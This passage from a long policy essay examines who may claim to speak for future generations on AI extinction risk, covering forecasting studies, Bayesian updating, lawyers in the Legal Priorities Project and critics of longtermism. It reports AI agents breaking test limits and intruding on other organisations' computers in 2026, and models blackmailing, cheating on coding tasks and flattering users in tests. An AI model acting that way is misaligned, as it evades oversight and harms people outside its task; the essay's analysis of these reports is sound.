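| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 6% | 32.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Most people who have studied alignment carefully agree on a solution in theory | 2% | 23.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 40% | 18.9% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
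| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 28% | 16.7% | 1% | 0.02% |

The finding by independent testers was one of the best cruxes. The testers could be METR, which assesses whether AI systems have dangerous abilities, or a similar group. Sceptics would become ten times as worried if such a group reached this conclusion, though they gave that only a 1 per cent chance. The worried group's views would hardly change either way. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a typical disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

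These are rough numbers from very small groups. When the researchers asked almost the same question in a form that took participants about ten minutes, the worried group's estimates were 20 per cent if it happened and 12 per cent if it didn't. People may also have imagined different events. Asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may picture it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture a harmless program that meets the definition on a technicality. An advocate offering a fair test has to describe the event in detail.

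Each group thought the most informative event that could happen before 2030 was a change of mind among people like themselves. Sceptics cared most about superforecasters' views, and the worried group cared most about alignment researchers' views. This may be sensible, because experts who change their minds have probably learned something new. But outsiders can check very little when a campaigner promises to reconsider if her colleagues do.

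Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* disagreed about what to conclude. One suggested that worried people need longer arguments because they expect a break with the past, while sceptics can point out that such a break has never happened before. Another thought this was probably right, but replied that a long argument is probably weak if people with a good forecasting record hear it and barely change their minds. Long arguments about the future often fail, so officials have reason to be suspicious of them. But if officials considered only precedents, they would have to dismiss every warning of a new kind of disaster.

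The groups' estimates were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including the loss of half the population or very low well-being. The median worried participant gave a 40 per cent chance that AI would cause at least one of these harms, and the median sceptic gave 30 per cent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. These sceptics might be more receptive to an advocate who speaks for people in the year 2700 than to one who speaks for people in 2090.

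### When calm and alarm both count as evidence

Asking advocates what would change their minds is pointless if they can fit any outcome into their theory. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accuse Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of having such a theory in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three critics are founders of the AI company Mechanize and have a stake in the dispute, since people who share the book's views tell them their work will destroy the world.

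Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods give AI systems goals very different from ours, and that a sufficiently powerful system would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing its goals. In support, they list cases of AI models blackmailing people in tests, cheating on programming tasks and flattering users. But they consider a model's friendliness weak evidence about its goals, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could be just as suspicious of a coworker who brings biscuits to the office. She may be planning to poison everybody, they argue, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligence but none about the systems that come before it.

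It can be reasonable to treat good behaviour as weaker evidence than bad behaviour. A shopkeeper learns a lot if he catches an assistant stealing, but only a little if nothing is missing on a day when the assistant knew about the cameras. Still, if missing money would make him more suspicious, it follows from probability theory that finding nothing missing should make him at least slightly less suspicious.

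The usual method for such revisions is Bayesian reasoning, which compares how likely an event was if a theory is true with how likely it was if the theory is false. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) says that Narayanan and Kapoor misunderstood the basics of this method. For example, a civil servant might give the worried view of AI a 5 per cent chance of being right. She thinks that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, has a 60 per cent chance of escaping from a test this year if that view is right and a 20 per cent chance if it is wrong. An escape is therefore three times as likely if the worried view is right.

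Out of 1,000 possible worlds, the worried view is right in 50, and an agent escapes in 30 of those. The view is wrong in the other 950, and an agent escapes in 190 of those. An agent therefore escapes in 220 worlds in total, and the worried view is right in 30 of them, so if an agent escapes, her belief should rise to about 14 per cent. If the year passes without an escape, she is in one of the other 780 worlds. The worried view is right in 20 of those, so her belief should fall to just under 3 per cent.

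She could also have thought that escapes were rare on either view, with chances of 3 per cent and 1 per cent. An escape would still raise her belief from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent, but a quiet year would lower it only to 4.9 per cent. Campaigners can therefore be justified in giving little weight to a quiet year, as long as they said beforehand that they expected one. Many quiet years should still lower their confidence.

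Campaigners who want an event to test their theory have to decide beforehand whether it would raise or lower their estimate of the risk, and the theory is harder to defend if they haven't. Rosenberg and colleagues asked two versions of a question about AI systems killing increasing numbers of people in separate events before 2030. In both versions, the worried group's median estimate of existential catastrophe was about 23 per cent if this didn't happen. If it did, the estimate rose to 37 per cent in one version but fell to 17 per cent in the other, which gave participants more time. Both reactions make some sense, since the deaths would show that AI is dangerous but might also frighten governments into controlling it.

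A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objected to the demand for one particular kind of evidence. Theory can justify a warning. An engineer can calculate that a bridge will collapse under a heavy lorry before any lorry has crossed it, because people have tested the theory on thousands of other bridges. Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on a comparison between AI training and evolution, which produced creatures with unexpected desires. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can act only on genes, while AI training adjusts every part of the network that produces the behaviour. If they are right, developers should be able to predict an AI system's goals from its training much better than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest.

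Two people can also share so many assumptions that no early event would show which of them is right. Both may expect AI agents to become extremely capable and independent, while one thinks people will keep control and the other thinks they won't. They may predict much the same things until very late, which makes the optimist's theory as hard to test as the pessimist's. *Why They Disagree*, a study of arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, traces disagreement about existential risk to different beliefs about causes, in particular about whether the behaviour of complex systems follows from their design or emerges unplanned. Testing that narrower question might be more useful than another survey of extinction estimates.

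### The agent incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, leading AI developers disclosed that agents had gone beyond the limits set for them during tests and training, and that some had broken into other organisations' computers. These incidents confirm that developers can lose control of the systems they are testing, and that agents sometimes take harmful actions nobody asked for.

Campaigners now have more reason to call loss of control a practical problem. Barnett and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the most plausible future risks were those with direct precedents in existing systems. Loss of control has had such precedents since the summer of 2026, so by that standard it deserves more attention than it did in 2025.

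The incidents also give some support to the view that developers will make AI safe by finding and correcting mistakes. Developers discovered the agents, stopped them and improved their safeguards. But further incidents occurred in September, after developers had responded to those in July. A few more years of records would help show whether the corrections are keeping up with the agents' abilities.

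The less likely the incidents would have been if the worried view were wrong, the more they should change someone's mind. If she thought them 90 per cent likely on the worried view and 30 per cent likely otherwise, a belief of 5 per cent again rises to 14 per cent. If she already expected poorly secured tests to go wrong, and so would have said 60 per cent instead of 30, it rises only to about 7 per cent. The median sceptic in the 2023 study started at 0.1 per cent and would reach 0.3 per cent even with the larger update.

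Repeating the update for each new incident as if the incidents were unrelated would be a mistake. Four independent events, each three times more likely if the worried view is true than if it is false, would raise belief in that view from 5 per cent to 81 per cent. But if similar agents escape because similar test environments have similar faults, the fourth escape adds little evidence beyond the first three.

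None of this settles whether AI will cause human extinction. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, the scenario most directly linked to extinction involves people losing control of an AI system with superhuman ability to reason and plan. Such a system might treat human oversight as an obstacle and, through indifference to our survival, change the environment so much that we die out. An agent that breaks into a server to get a better test score has bypassed oversight and may have been indifferent to the harm it caused. But this doesn't show that it can keep evading human control once people try to stop it, support itself without them, or kill them all.

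Small disagreements about how likely each further step is lead to large disagreements about the risk of extinction. If five more things must go wrong and each has a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the overall risk is about 3 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance, it is 59 per cent. Sceptics in the 2023 study stressed how many things would have to go wrong, while one worried participant argued that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. People can now look at what agents did in the incidents, which provides evidence about the early steps but very little about the later ones.

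### People who can never object

Better forecasts would not resolve the objection that unborn people can never contradict their advocates. Even if everyone agreed on the risk of extinction and how much a ten-year pause in AI development would reduce it, a campaigner and a cancer researcher could still disagree about whether people in 2200 would have wanted the pause.

Some of today's children will still be alive in 2100 and can speak for themselves. People not yet born can't object, so the living need some substitute for their objections.

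Advocates can start by giving reasons that others can examine. A campaigner for strict licensing can tell a committee that future generations will need to govern themselves, that certain AI systems could prevent this, and that licensing would stop companies from building those systems, rather than claim that future generations want licensing. A listener can dispute each of these reasons without knowing what anyone in 2200 wants. Narayanan and Kapoor's standard of public justification would require more, because reasonable people could still reject the conclusion. Applied strictly, that standard would prevent governments from acting on almost any disputed danger, including a new disease in its first weeks. Requiring only reasons that opponents can examine is an easier standard to meet, and it would still expose advocates who invoke future generations without giving any.

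Campaigners can also say in advance what would make them withdraw a claim about later people's interests. A campaigner who supports licensing because it protects people's freedom to choose their future could promise to oppose it if, after five years, only two companies could afford a licence. The law would then have helped to create a concentration of power that later generations might inherit. This condition doesn't depend on the probability of extinction. Her response would show whether she was still thinking about the people she claimed to represent or had become attached to the law.

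Open rivals can contradict some of these claims. If a campaigner and a medical researcher both claim to speak for people in 2200, an official can ask each to summarise the other's case, as the 2023 study did, and then explain what is wrong with it. Outsiders can also help if they can see the details. The Forecasting Research Institute revised both *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the expert panel, and the accompanying report because readers had noticed a mistake. The Institute had misleadingly presented the results of a question that it would score against other people's forecasts.

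All these substitutes depend on people alive now, who may share the same blind spots. Campaigners and companies could argue fiercely about safety while both supporting a compromise that would harm people in the next century. Open debate between them would reveal many errors, but perhaps not that one, because neither side would have a reason to mention it.

### Claims that AI is safe or that speed will help

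People who want faster AI development also make claims about the future that nobody can check in time. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase" existential risk. Englander objected that they can't be confident of this if the risk is too uncertain to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor could avoid the inconsistency by offering evidence about particular restrictions, for instance that a ban on publishing AI models would leave fewer people able to find the models' faults.

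They argue in a footnote that the burden of proof is heavier for people who want to restrict others' freedom, who must justify their estimates and so must answer the concern that those estimates are too high. This seems right for a product that endangers only the people who choose to use it, but it is less convincing when somebody exposes other people to danger. A neighbour who wants to store dynamite in her garage, for example, can't demand that everyone else prove it will explode.

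*Big bang, low bar* (2024), a paper on how the public should assess such risks, argues that people need good grounds to dismiss a danger confidently when the stakes are high. It criticises a *Nature* editorial that dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about AI, although leading scientists such as Stuart Russell had raised the concerns, and argues that the journal could not have had the expertise to be so sure. The bar for investigating a possible catastrophe is low, so an official may have reason to look into a warning she would not yet act on.

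Physicists have faced similar questions. Scientists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, argued that an experiment was safe enough because the risk of disaster was provably small or no worse than natural risks. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* calls this argument naive and suggests that they would meet much stronger resistance today. But it also warns against being swayed by every remote possibility with enormous stakes. Before acting on one, people should at least be confident that its probability isn't below some minimum, and should look for other possibilities with similar stakes. Someone worried about AI-caused extinction would then also have to consider the chance that slower AI progress leaves humanity unprepared for some other disaster.

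Claims that AI will be safe can also be made to fit contrary evidence. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to make AI safe by releasing successive versions and correcting the problems they find, and they point out that AI models have become much more obedient over the years. But if a year without serious incidents and an AI's escape followed by a repair both count as evidence that this method works, they need to say what would count as failure. They could specify a number of serious incidents per year, or a fault that keeps returning after several repairs.

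The same applies to claims about the benefits of rapid AI development. A company can credit speed if new medicines arrive early and blame regulation if they arrive late. The patients it says a delay would kill may not have been born yet, and they can't confirm the claim, just as people in 2200 can't confirm what a campaigner says about them. The company could instead write down how many months sooner it expects a particular treatment to reach patients, and a campaigner could write down which failures she expects within two years if development continues at its present pace. An official could keep both predictions and check them after the two years.

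## Who the advocates are and to whom they answer

People living in 2200 can't vouch for an advocate today, so an official deciding how far to trust her has to look at who she is, how her organisation chooses what to ask for, and who could make it change course. Most campaign groups reveal little about these things beyond what they publish, but one let an outsider sit in on its meetings.

### Lawyers who choose their own cause

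*Existential Advocacy* (Bliss 2024) is the first empirical study of lawyers who work on existential risk. Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, spent five months in 2021 and 2022 observing the Legal Priorities Project, a non-profit that students and a visiting professor at Harvard Law School founded in 2020. He sat in on 59 online meetings and read internal documents. Over three years he also interviewed 53 people from the project and other organisations in the field, and attended more than twenty conferences and workshops.

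About a dozen people attended the project's general meetings. Its members had borrowed their method from effective altruism, the movement for doing as much good as possible. They began without a cause and compared possible ones by how many people each problem affected and how badly, whether others were already working on it, and whether lawyers could make any difference. At first this led them to engineered pandemics, because they thought AI was important but doubted that they could do much about it. They turned to AI when they saw more opportunities for legal and political action.

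Lawyers who work for social change often start with a community that has already demanded a remedy. Nobody had asked the project's members for help, so they had to decide whom to help and how.

Bliss came to take part in the project's strategic discussions, and he agrees with its members that existential risk matters. He invited participants to comment on a draft, and he admits that his warm relationship with them probably coloured some of his interpretations. His praise for their open-mindedness therefore calls for some caution. The doubts they expressed about their own position are easier to believe, since neither he nor they had much reason to exaggerate them.

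### Answering to one's own reasoning

A lawyer's duties to her clients are fairly clear, and an unhappy client can find another lawyer. But according to Bliss, American rules of professional conduct say very little about duties to a cause or to the wider group a case affects. The main exception is a preface that calls the lawyer a "public citizen" with a special responsibility for justice. A lawyer who misjudges what people in 2200 need is unlikely to be disciplined for it.

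At one meeting, Bliss suggested names for the kind of accountability the project's members might have. One member preferred the term "internal accountability", in contrast to external accountability, in which living people tell an advocate what they think of her work. The member thought that people who try to protect future generations have to find accountability in the integrity of their own moral reasoning and in their commitment to doing as much good as possible.

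This standard is demanding for anyone who takes it seriously, but it is closer to conscience than to accountability in the usual sense, because the advocate both makes the decision and judges it. A surgeon who thinks honestly about her mistakes will probably improve, but her hospital should still have someone else review the deaths on her ward.

Some participants objected to saying that they "represent" future generations. They thought the word implied a fiduciary relationship, a legal duty to put another person's interests first, and they couldn't see how anyone could have one with people who can't communicate. Others placed themselves in the civil rights tradition and spoke of giving a voice to people who lack one. Bliss doesn't count how many took each view. But since some lawyers who specialize in the problem hesitate to call themselves representatives, a campaign group that uses the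 word freely should be able to explain why it does.

Participants had two main ideas about what future people would want. The first was to have their basic needs met, including survival and a minimum of well-being. The second was to have their options left open, because human values have changed greatly over the centuries and will probably change again. Both ideas support preventing extinction and permanent tyranny, but they offer little guidance on ordinary laws.

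They disagreed more about what they owed living people. One thought it might be "almost irresponsible" to follow prevailing opinion, since people tend to ignore unlikely disasters and distant generations. Another argued that concern for future people was more inclusive than democracy, which counts only the preferences of people now alive. But most thought they should answer to living people too. Some feared that if they answered only to an abstract future population, they would adjust their method to suit themselves.

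They sometimes guarded against this by comparing their spending with what the same money could do for people alive now. The $5,000 that paid for an event about future generations could have saved a child from dying of a preventable illness. A $50,000 conference uses money that could have saved ten children, and anyone who thinks about it this way will want a good reason to hold it.

The comparison is useful against waste and self-indulgence, but it won't restrain someone who gives full weight to very large future populations. If 10^16 people may live later, a conference that reduces the risk of extinction by one in a trillion saves 10,000 lives in expectation, which outweighs the lives of ten children. Advocates also impose the comparison on themselves and can relax it when they like, and the children's parents have no say.

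The project's litigation plans raised a similar difficulty with living clients. A man who sues a neighboring laboratory over a dangerous leak, for example, may want quick compensation, while his lawyers want a judgment that will make other laboratories safer for decades. He can at least reject a settlement or drop the case. Participants expected such conflicts, and an internal report said the project should avoid the kind of civil rights case in which lawyers had overridden or misrepresented their clients.

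### Doubt inside and confidence outside

Advocates' colleagues can do some of the correcting that unborn people can't. At the project's meetings, members often suggested a round of counterarguments, and organisations in the wider movement offered prizes for the best criticism of its usual conclusions. One participant said that anyone who proved AI safety was not a big risk would be celebrated. Bliss found that people there questioned basic assumptions more than he was used to at universities.

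However, the meetings included only people who had joined and stayed. People who thought the whole enterprise misguided would probably have gone elsewhere, so Bliss couldn't have observed their silence. One participant also worried that members might be too nice to one another to disagree openly.

Participants told Bliss that they often played down their doubts when they spoke to policymakers, and one said, "you need to speak a different dialect with them". Most lobbyists simplify, and a minister with ten minutes to spare won't want a detailed discussion of probabilities. But she may then hear the conclusions without the doubts that made the advocates' internal discussion worth trusting. If the simplification goes as far as exaggerating the evidence, it is also the kind of misuse of power that Rubenstein wants officials to look for. The minister could ask which objection the advocate's own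 colleagues find hardest to answer.

### Who belongs to the community

Participants themselves thought that white men and people from the Global North (mainly the rich countries of Europe and North America) were overrepresented in their community. The project was more diverse than most organisations in the field, with members who had trained in law on several continents. But the movement had begun with conversations in Oxford, mostly among white men.

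Surveys of effective altruists give a rough idea of the wider community. The latest, from 2024, had 2,078 respondents. Bliss cites the 2020 survey.

| | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 70.5% | 68.8% |
| White | 75.9% | 75.0% |
| Median age | 27 | 31 |
| Average age | 29 | 32.4 |

The respondents have grown older, but the share of men has hardly changed. The figures for race are harder to compare because a later table from the same series of surveys gives 81.5 per cent white for 2020 instead of 75.9. The racial makeup may therefore have changed more than the two columns show.

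Respondents were unusual in other ways too. In 2024, 70 per cent placed themselves on the left or centre-left and 4.5 per cent on the right. A quarter were vegan. Among those who named a university they had attended, nearly 30 per cent had been to one ranked in the world's top 25.

Nobody knows how well the survey reflects the community, since less involved people are probably less likely to answer. Many effective altruists work on poverty or animal welfare rather than AI, and many AI campaigners are not effective altruists, especially since unions and religious groups joined the campaign in 2026. The survey is therefore a better guide to the circles where much of the early work on existential risk began than to the people who now sign declarations on AI.

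Much of the field's money comes from wealthy donors and from foundations such as Open Philanthropy, which had directed $336 million to AI safety research according to *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, had pledged much of his fortune to reducing existential risk before he was convicted of fraud. Bliss estimated that after his downfall, donors' commitments to effective altruism as a whole probably still exceeded $10 billion.

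His downfall also showed how much power donors have. Funding in the field fell sharply for reasons unrelated to how well anyone was serving future generations. An organisation can misjudge the interests of people in 2200 and carry on, but it may have to close if it loses its main donor.

The Legal Priorities Project tried to widen the community by supporting new programmes in the Global South. A Kenyan member ran an eleven-week fellowship for about sixty law students in Nairobi. At first, some of them found longtermism "almost ridiculous" compared with poverty, hunger and corruption. By the end, according to his own survey, they rated people in the far future as the cause that deserved the most concern.

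The students may have changed their minds because the arguments were good, but the person who presented those arguments and then asked the students what they thought already accepted them. To find out whether people in Nairobi had influenced the project, those running it would have to look for changes in its priorities. Adding recruits who have come to agree with an organisation makes its membership resemble humanity more closely, but doesn't make the organisation more likely to say what most people think.

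Diplomats from the Global South were harder to persuade. Participants told Bliss that some resisted proposals on existential risk, partly because the proposals seemed to draw attention away from problems their own people already had, and partly because they distrusted the countries the theories came from. Unlike the advocates, these diplomats answer to governments, though not all of those governments are accountable to their citizens.

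### The charge that the claims serve a narrow group

Several critics go further and argue that people who claim to speak for humanity are promoting the values or interests of a small part of it. Their complaints differ, and some are better supported than others.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticized the field from within. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that its most influential approach ties the study of extinction to a particular vision of a technologically advanced future that most of the world has never been asked about. They wanted a wider range of people to help decide which risks to study and what to do about them.

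"Existential risk" is not a neutral term. Anyone who warns that humanity may lose its prospects needs some idea of what those prospects are. If people lived peacefully as farmers for the next million years and never developed advanced technology, they might be content, but on some definitions humanity would have suffered an existential catastrophe. An advocate who claims a mandate to prevent existential risk may also be claiming a mandate to prevent that future.

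Cremer and Kemp's argument has less force against campaigners who simply want to keep people alive, since people can oppose extinction without wanting a technological utopia. They also did not measure what a more representative group would have chosen. Bliss cites them among critics who think that the community discourages certain objections, but he saw the opposite. Both accounts could be accurate, because a dozen lawyers may welcome criticism that grantmakers would rather not hear.

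In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres grouped seven overlapping movements under one acronym. The seven include effective altruism, longtermism, and transhumanism, which aims to improve human beings through technology. Gebru and Torres traced the movements' ideas back to twentieth-century eugenics and argued that these ideas inspired the race to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental tasks.

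Their history helps explain why people who warn about powerful AI and people who build it often know one another and use the same vocabulary. It also suggests that today's campaigners may have inherited some of the older movements' assumptions about which lives are valuable, but it can't prove that on its own, since someone may join a protest against AI companies without having heard of transhumanism.

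A claim's origin also doesn't settle whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson were leading eugenicists, and medical researchers still use the methods they developed for measuring correlation. If an engineer shows that an AI system can evade its controls, it is irrelevant where her ideas came from, because other people can repeat the test. Their origin matters more when she asks people to trust her judgement about what later generations would want. She is then making a claim partly about herself, so it is fair to ask where her values came from.

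In "AI safety on whose terms?", a 2023 editorial in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued that technical experts should not decide by themselves which harms count or whose values an AI system should follow. Engineers can't guarantee a system's safety by improving the software alone, because safety also depends on the people and institutions that use it.

The editorial cites no survey, but this part of its argument doesn't need one. Suppose that a program for screening job applicants does only what its makers intended, and that it rejects nearly everyone with a gap in their employment history. An engineer could call it safe because it is under control. A woman who took five years off to care for her mother might disagree, and no test of the software will show which of them is using the word correctly. Lazar and Nelson left open the factual question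 of whether a wider group would also care less about extinction. YouGov's finding that more Americans are very concerned about jobs and fake videos than about extinction suggests that it might.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), a study of how the field produces knowledge, Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors described a community whose members meet on web forums, give one another career advice, publish forecasts and research, and run prize competitions. These activities strengthen one another. A student might discover the subject on a forum, win a prize for an essay about it, and take a job with a group whose forecasts people discuss on the same forum.

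An official who hears similar warnings from six organisations may therefore have heard fewer than six independent opinions. If their staff learned from the same forum and depend on the same foundation, a mistake could spread easily among them. But people also come to agree when they have seen the same good evidence. Heart surgeons, for example, also train together and read the same journals. Ahmed and her co-authors showed how a shared belief could sustain itself in this community, but each belief still needs to be checked separately.

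Many of the people Bliss interviewed were reluctant to call themselves effective altruists or longtermists because they worried that a strong group identity would put pressure on them to conform. They may still have conformed despite being aware of that risk.

### The illusion of neutrality

Müller and Spielkamp wrote their position paper for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. They accept that future people matter and that AI poses long-term risks, but they object that campaigns against human extinction appear politically neutral because almost everybody thinks extinction would be bad. According to Müller and Spielkamp, a particular way of counting often lies behind this agreement. It multiplies even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by an almost endless number of future lives, and the result outweighs anything that affects only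 living people. This method gives dignity and justice less weight because they are hard to express as numbers, not because anyone has shown that they matter less.

This describes the arithmetic fairly, but it is less accurate about the people who work in the field. Most participants in Bliss's study had doubts about strong longtermism. Müller and Spielkamp also say that people who worry about present harms and people who worry about future ones cannot have a genuine dialogue while such calculations dominate. Yet some of Bliss's participants worked on existential risk and gave their own money to fight global poverty.

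Their point about which dangers receive attention is harder to answer. They describe a chain of events in which governments violate human rights, democracy decays, countries stop cooperating, and nobody can deal with a threat to survival. They consider this about as plausible a path to the collapse of civilisation as AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, but think longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model. They admit this needs empirical research. If they are right, a group that cared only about humanity's survival could still serve it badly by focusing on the dangers its members already knew how to study.

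Müller and Spielkamp also give an example of what they call a direct channel of political influence. In 2022, a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder, placed Max Katz in the office of the American senator Martin Heinrich. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. The example doesn't show what Katz advised, or whether Heinrich would have acted differently without him. Many interest groups place people in such offices, so it matters more whether groups with less money can do the same.

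AlgorithmWatch also argues that longtermists focus on risks that don't threaten companies' profits. This criticism applies better to research on distant future systems than to a campaign for a ban on superintelligence, which would affect companies immediately. AlgorithmWatch has something to gain from the dispute too, because it competes with AI safety groups for attention. Neither this interest nor the safety groups' funding from Open Philanthropy refutes their arguments.

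Writers concerned with the Global South make a further criticism. In *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, one co-author accuses wealthy groups in the Global North of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". The paper mentions the misinformation that spread in Kenya even before chatbots made it easier to produce. But the paper also argues that the usual list of immediate harms doesn't capture what AI may do in the Global South, and that governments shouldn't dismiss existential risk entirely. If so, a government that replaced its AI safety advisers with their best-known Western critics might still not hear from people in countries such as Kenya.

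### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other harms?

Many critics claim that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. If they are right, advocates who claim to speak for humanity may be making some people's problems harder to solve. But the critics' argument has several steps, each of which could be wrong.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the steps in the argument that warnings about extinction distract from present harms. In one version, the warnings make AI seem more powerful and so attract investment and excitement, which then cause the distraction. A critic has to show that the warnings caused the investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT impressed investors, and the rapid development that followed made more people worry about extinction. Even if the warnings did attract money, the critic would still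 have to show that the money made governments or companies do less about present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the warnings distract ordinary readers from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 British. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines to read like the *New York Times*. Participants then rated what AI was capable of, how likely various outcomes were, and how much each would matter.

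The warnings raised people's estimates of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction even rated AI slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. People in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

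In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. The third experiment, which was larger, found no such drop, so the earlier result may have been due to chance. The experiments make it unlikely that reading a few alarming headlines causes people to forget about deepfakes or biased software.

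But a participant can rate two dangers as serious without choosing between them, while a minister with one free afternoon, or a foundation with $10 million to spend, can't give all of it to both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The paper contrasts them with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

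Researchers could test whether AI safety draws attention and money away from problems such as biased software by comparing how a parliament spent its hearings before and after the warnings of 2023, or by checking what AI safety donors had supported previously. The answer might differ between institutions. A regulator who moves ten inspectors from hiring software to superintelligence takes resources away from work on bias, but a donor who funds AI safety instead of malaria nets does not.

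Hearings can also cover both kinds of danger. *Big bang, low bar* asks why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks, and how they are connected. A rule requiring companies to report serious failures could reveal a biased benefits system as well as an agent that had escaped from a test. Advocates concerned with either kind of danger have good reason to support a rule that addresses both.

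### A shared danger and disputed remedies

People can warn humanity of a danger without being typical of it. In the 1970s, a small number of chemists worked out that gases from refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. The chemists were not a representative sample of the world's population, but everyone needed the ozone layer's protection from the sun's radiation, and later measurements showed that the chemists had been right to worry.

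The chemists' knowledge did not determine who should give up the gases first. Poorer countries wanted refrigerators too, and had done much less to cause the problem. Under the Montreal Protocol, the international treaty on the ozone layer, governments gave those countries more time to comply and later set up a fund to help them pay. If the chemists had written the rules alone, they might have protected the ozone layer just as well but left the poorest people to bear more of the cost.

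The American civil rights movement had a similar problem, even though its lawyers and the people they worked for broadly wanted the same thing. Bliss cites the legal scholar Derrick Bell, who argued in 1976 that the lawyers had put school integration first while Black parents in the South preferred to focus on the quality of education. Those parents were alive and could say what they wanted, so Bell's account suggests that advocates can pursue their own priorities even when they share a goal with the people they represent and can hear from them.

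Remedies for AI risk also burden some people more than others. Suppose a group of experts proposes a worldwide limit on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model, set just above the level that companies in California have already reached. A researcher there could keep using the models she has, while a hospital in rural Kenya with no radiologist might have to wait years for a system that could read its scans in local conditions. The researcher and the hospital's patients all want humanity to survive, but they may disagree about whether this limit is worth the delay, or about who should pay to make up for it.

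A wider group might still accept the limit, perhaps with money for hospitals or an exemption for medical systems. It might prefer inspections, or decide to deal first with companies that already use AI to watch their workers. Agreeing that extinction would be bad doesn't lead to any one of these choices, and people who have never waited for a radiologist may not think of all of them.

Many of the advocates in Bliss's study expected a larger movement to choose different priorities. They worried that recruiting the general public would turn existential risk into a party-political issue and weaken their careful method of setting priorities. Most also disliked campaigns that relied on fear, because strong emotions might pull the movement towards smaller, more immediate disasters. They may be right that the public would neglect the worst dangers. But if they keep the movement small for that reason,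 they are acting as trustees who expect many living people to disagree with them, and they can't also cite those people as supporters of the movement's priorities.

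## Companies and supporters of faster AI who claim the same people

People who want faster AI development also say they are acting for humanity. They usually mean people alive now, especially those who are ill or poor, and accuse AI safety advocates of sacrificing these people. An official may therefore receive two submissions in humanity's name, one asking her to halt a project and the other to speed it up.

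### Lives lost to delay

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known case for faster AI in his October 2023 essay "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his view that medicine is in "the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together. Fortune (2023) quotes him as writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he called it "a form of murder" to let people die by preventing the AI that would have saved them.

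Many of the patients Andreessen has in mind are alive and can say whether they agree with him. But he can't identify the patients a particular delay would kill, because nobody knows which discoveries it would postpone. And if blocking a cure is murder, as he claims, so is releasing an AI system that kills people whom another year of testing would have saved. A critic in Fortune (2023) raised the lives that AI might end, and doubted that anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. Whether a slowdown would affect those fields depends on the proposal. A halt to training the most powerful general models would not affect today's medical software, but it might delay a later model that could design better drugs.

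Company leaders make similar promises in milder language. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could increase abundance and help people discover new knowledge. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagined AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade. If he is right, each year of delay postpones ten years' worth of ordinary research. But both men have a financial interest in AGI, because their companies would sell it.

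### A calculation for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) worked out how long people alive today should want to delay superintelligence. He had earlier given longtermists one of their main arguments for caution, showing in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk, provided that future generations count. In the 2026 paper he deliberately left those generations out. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine changes radically.

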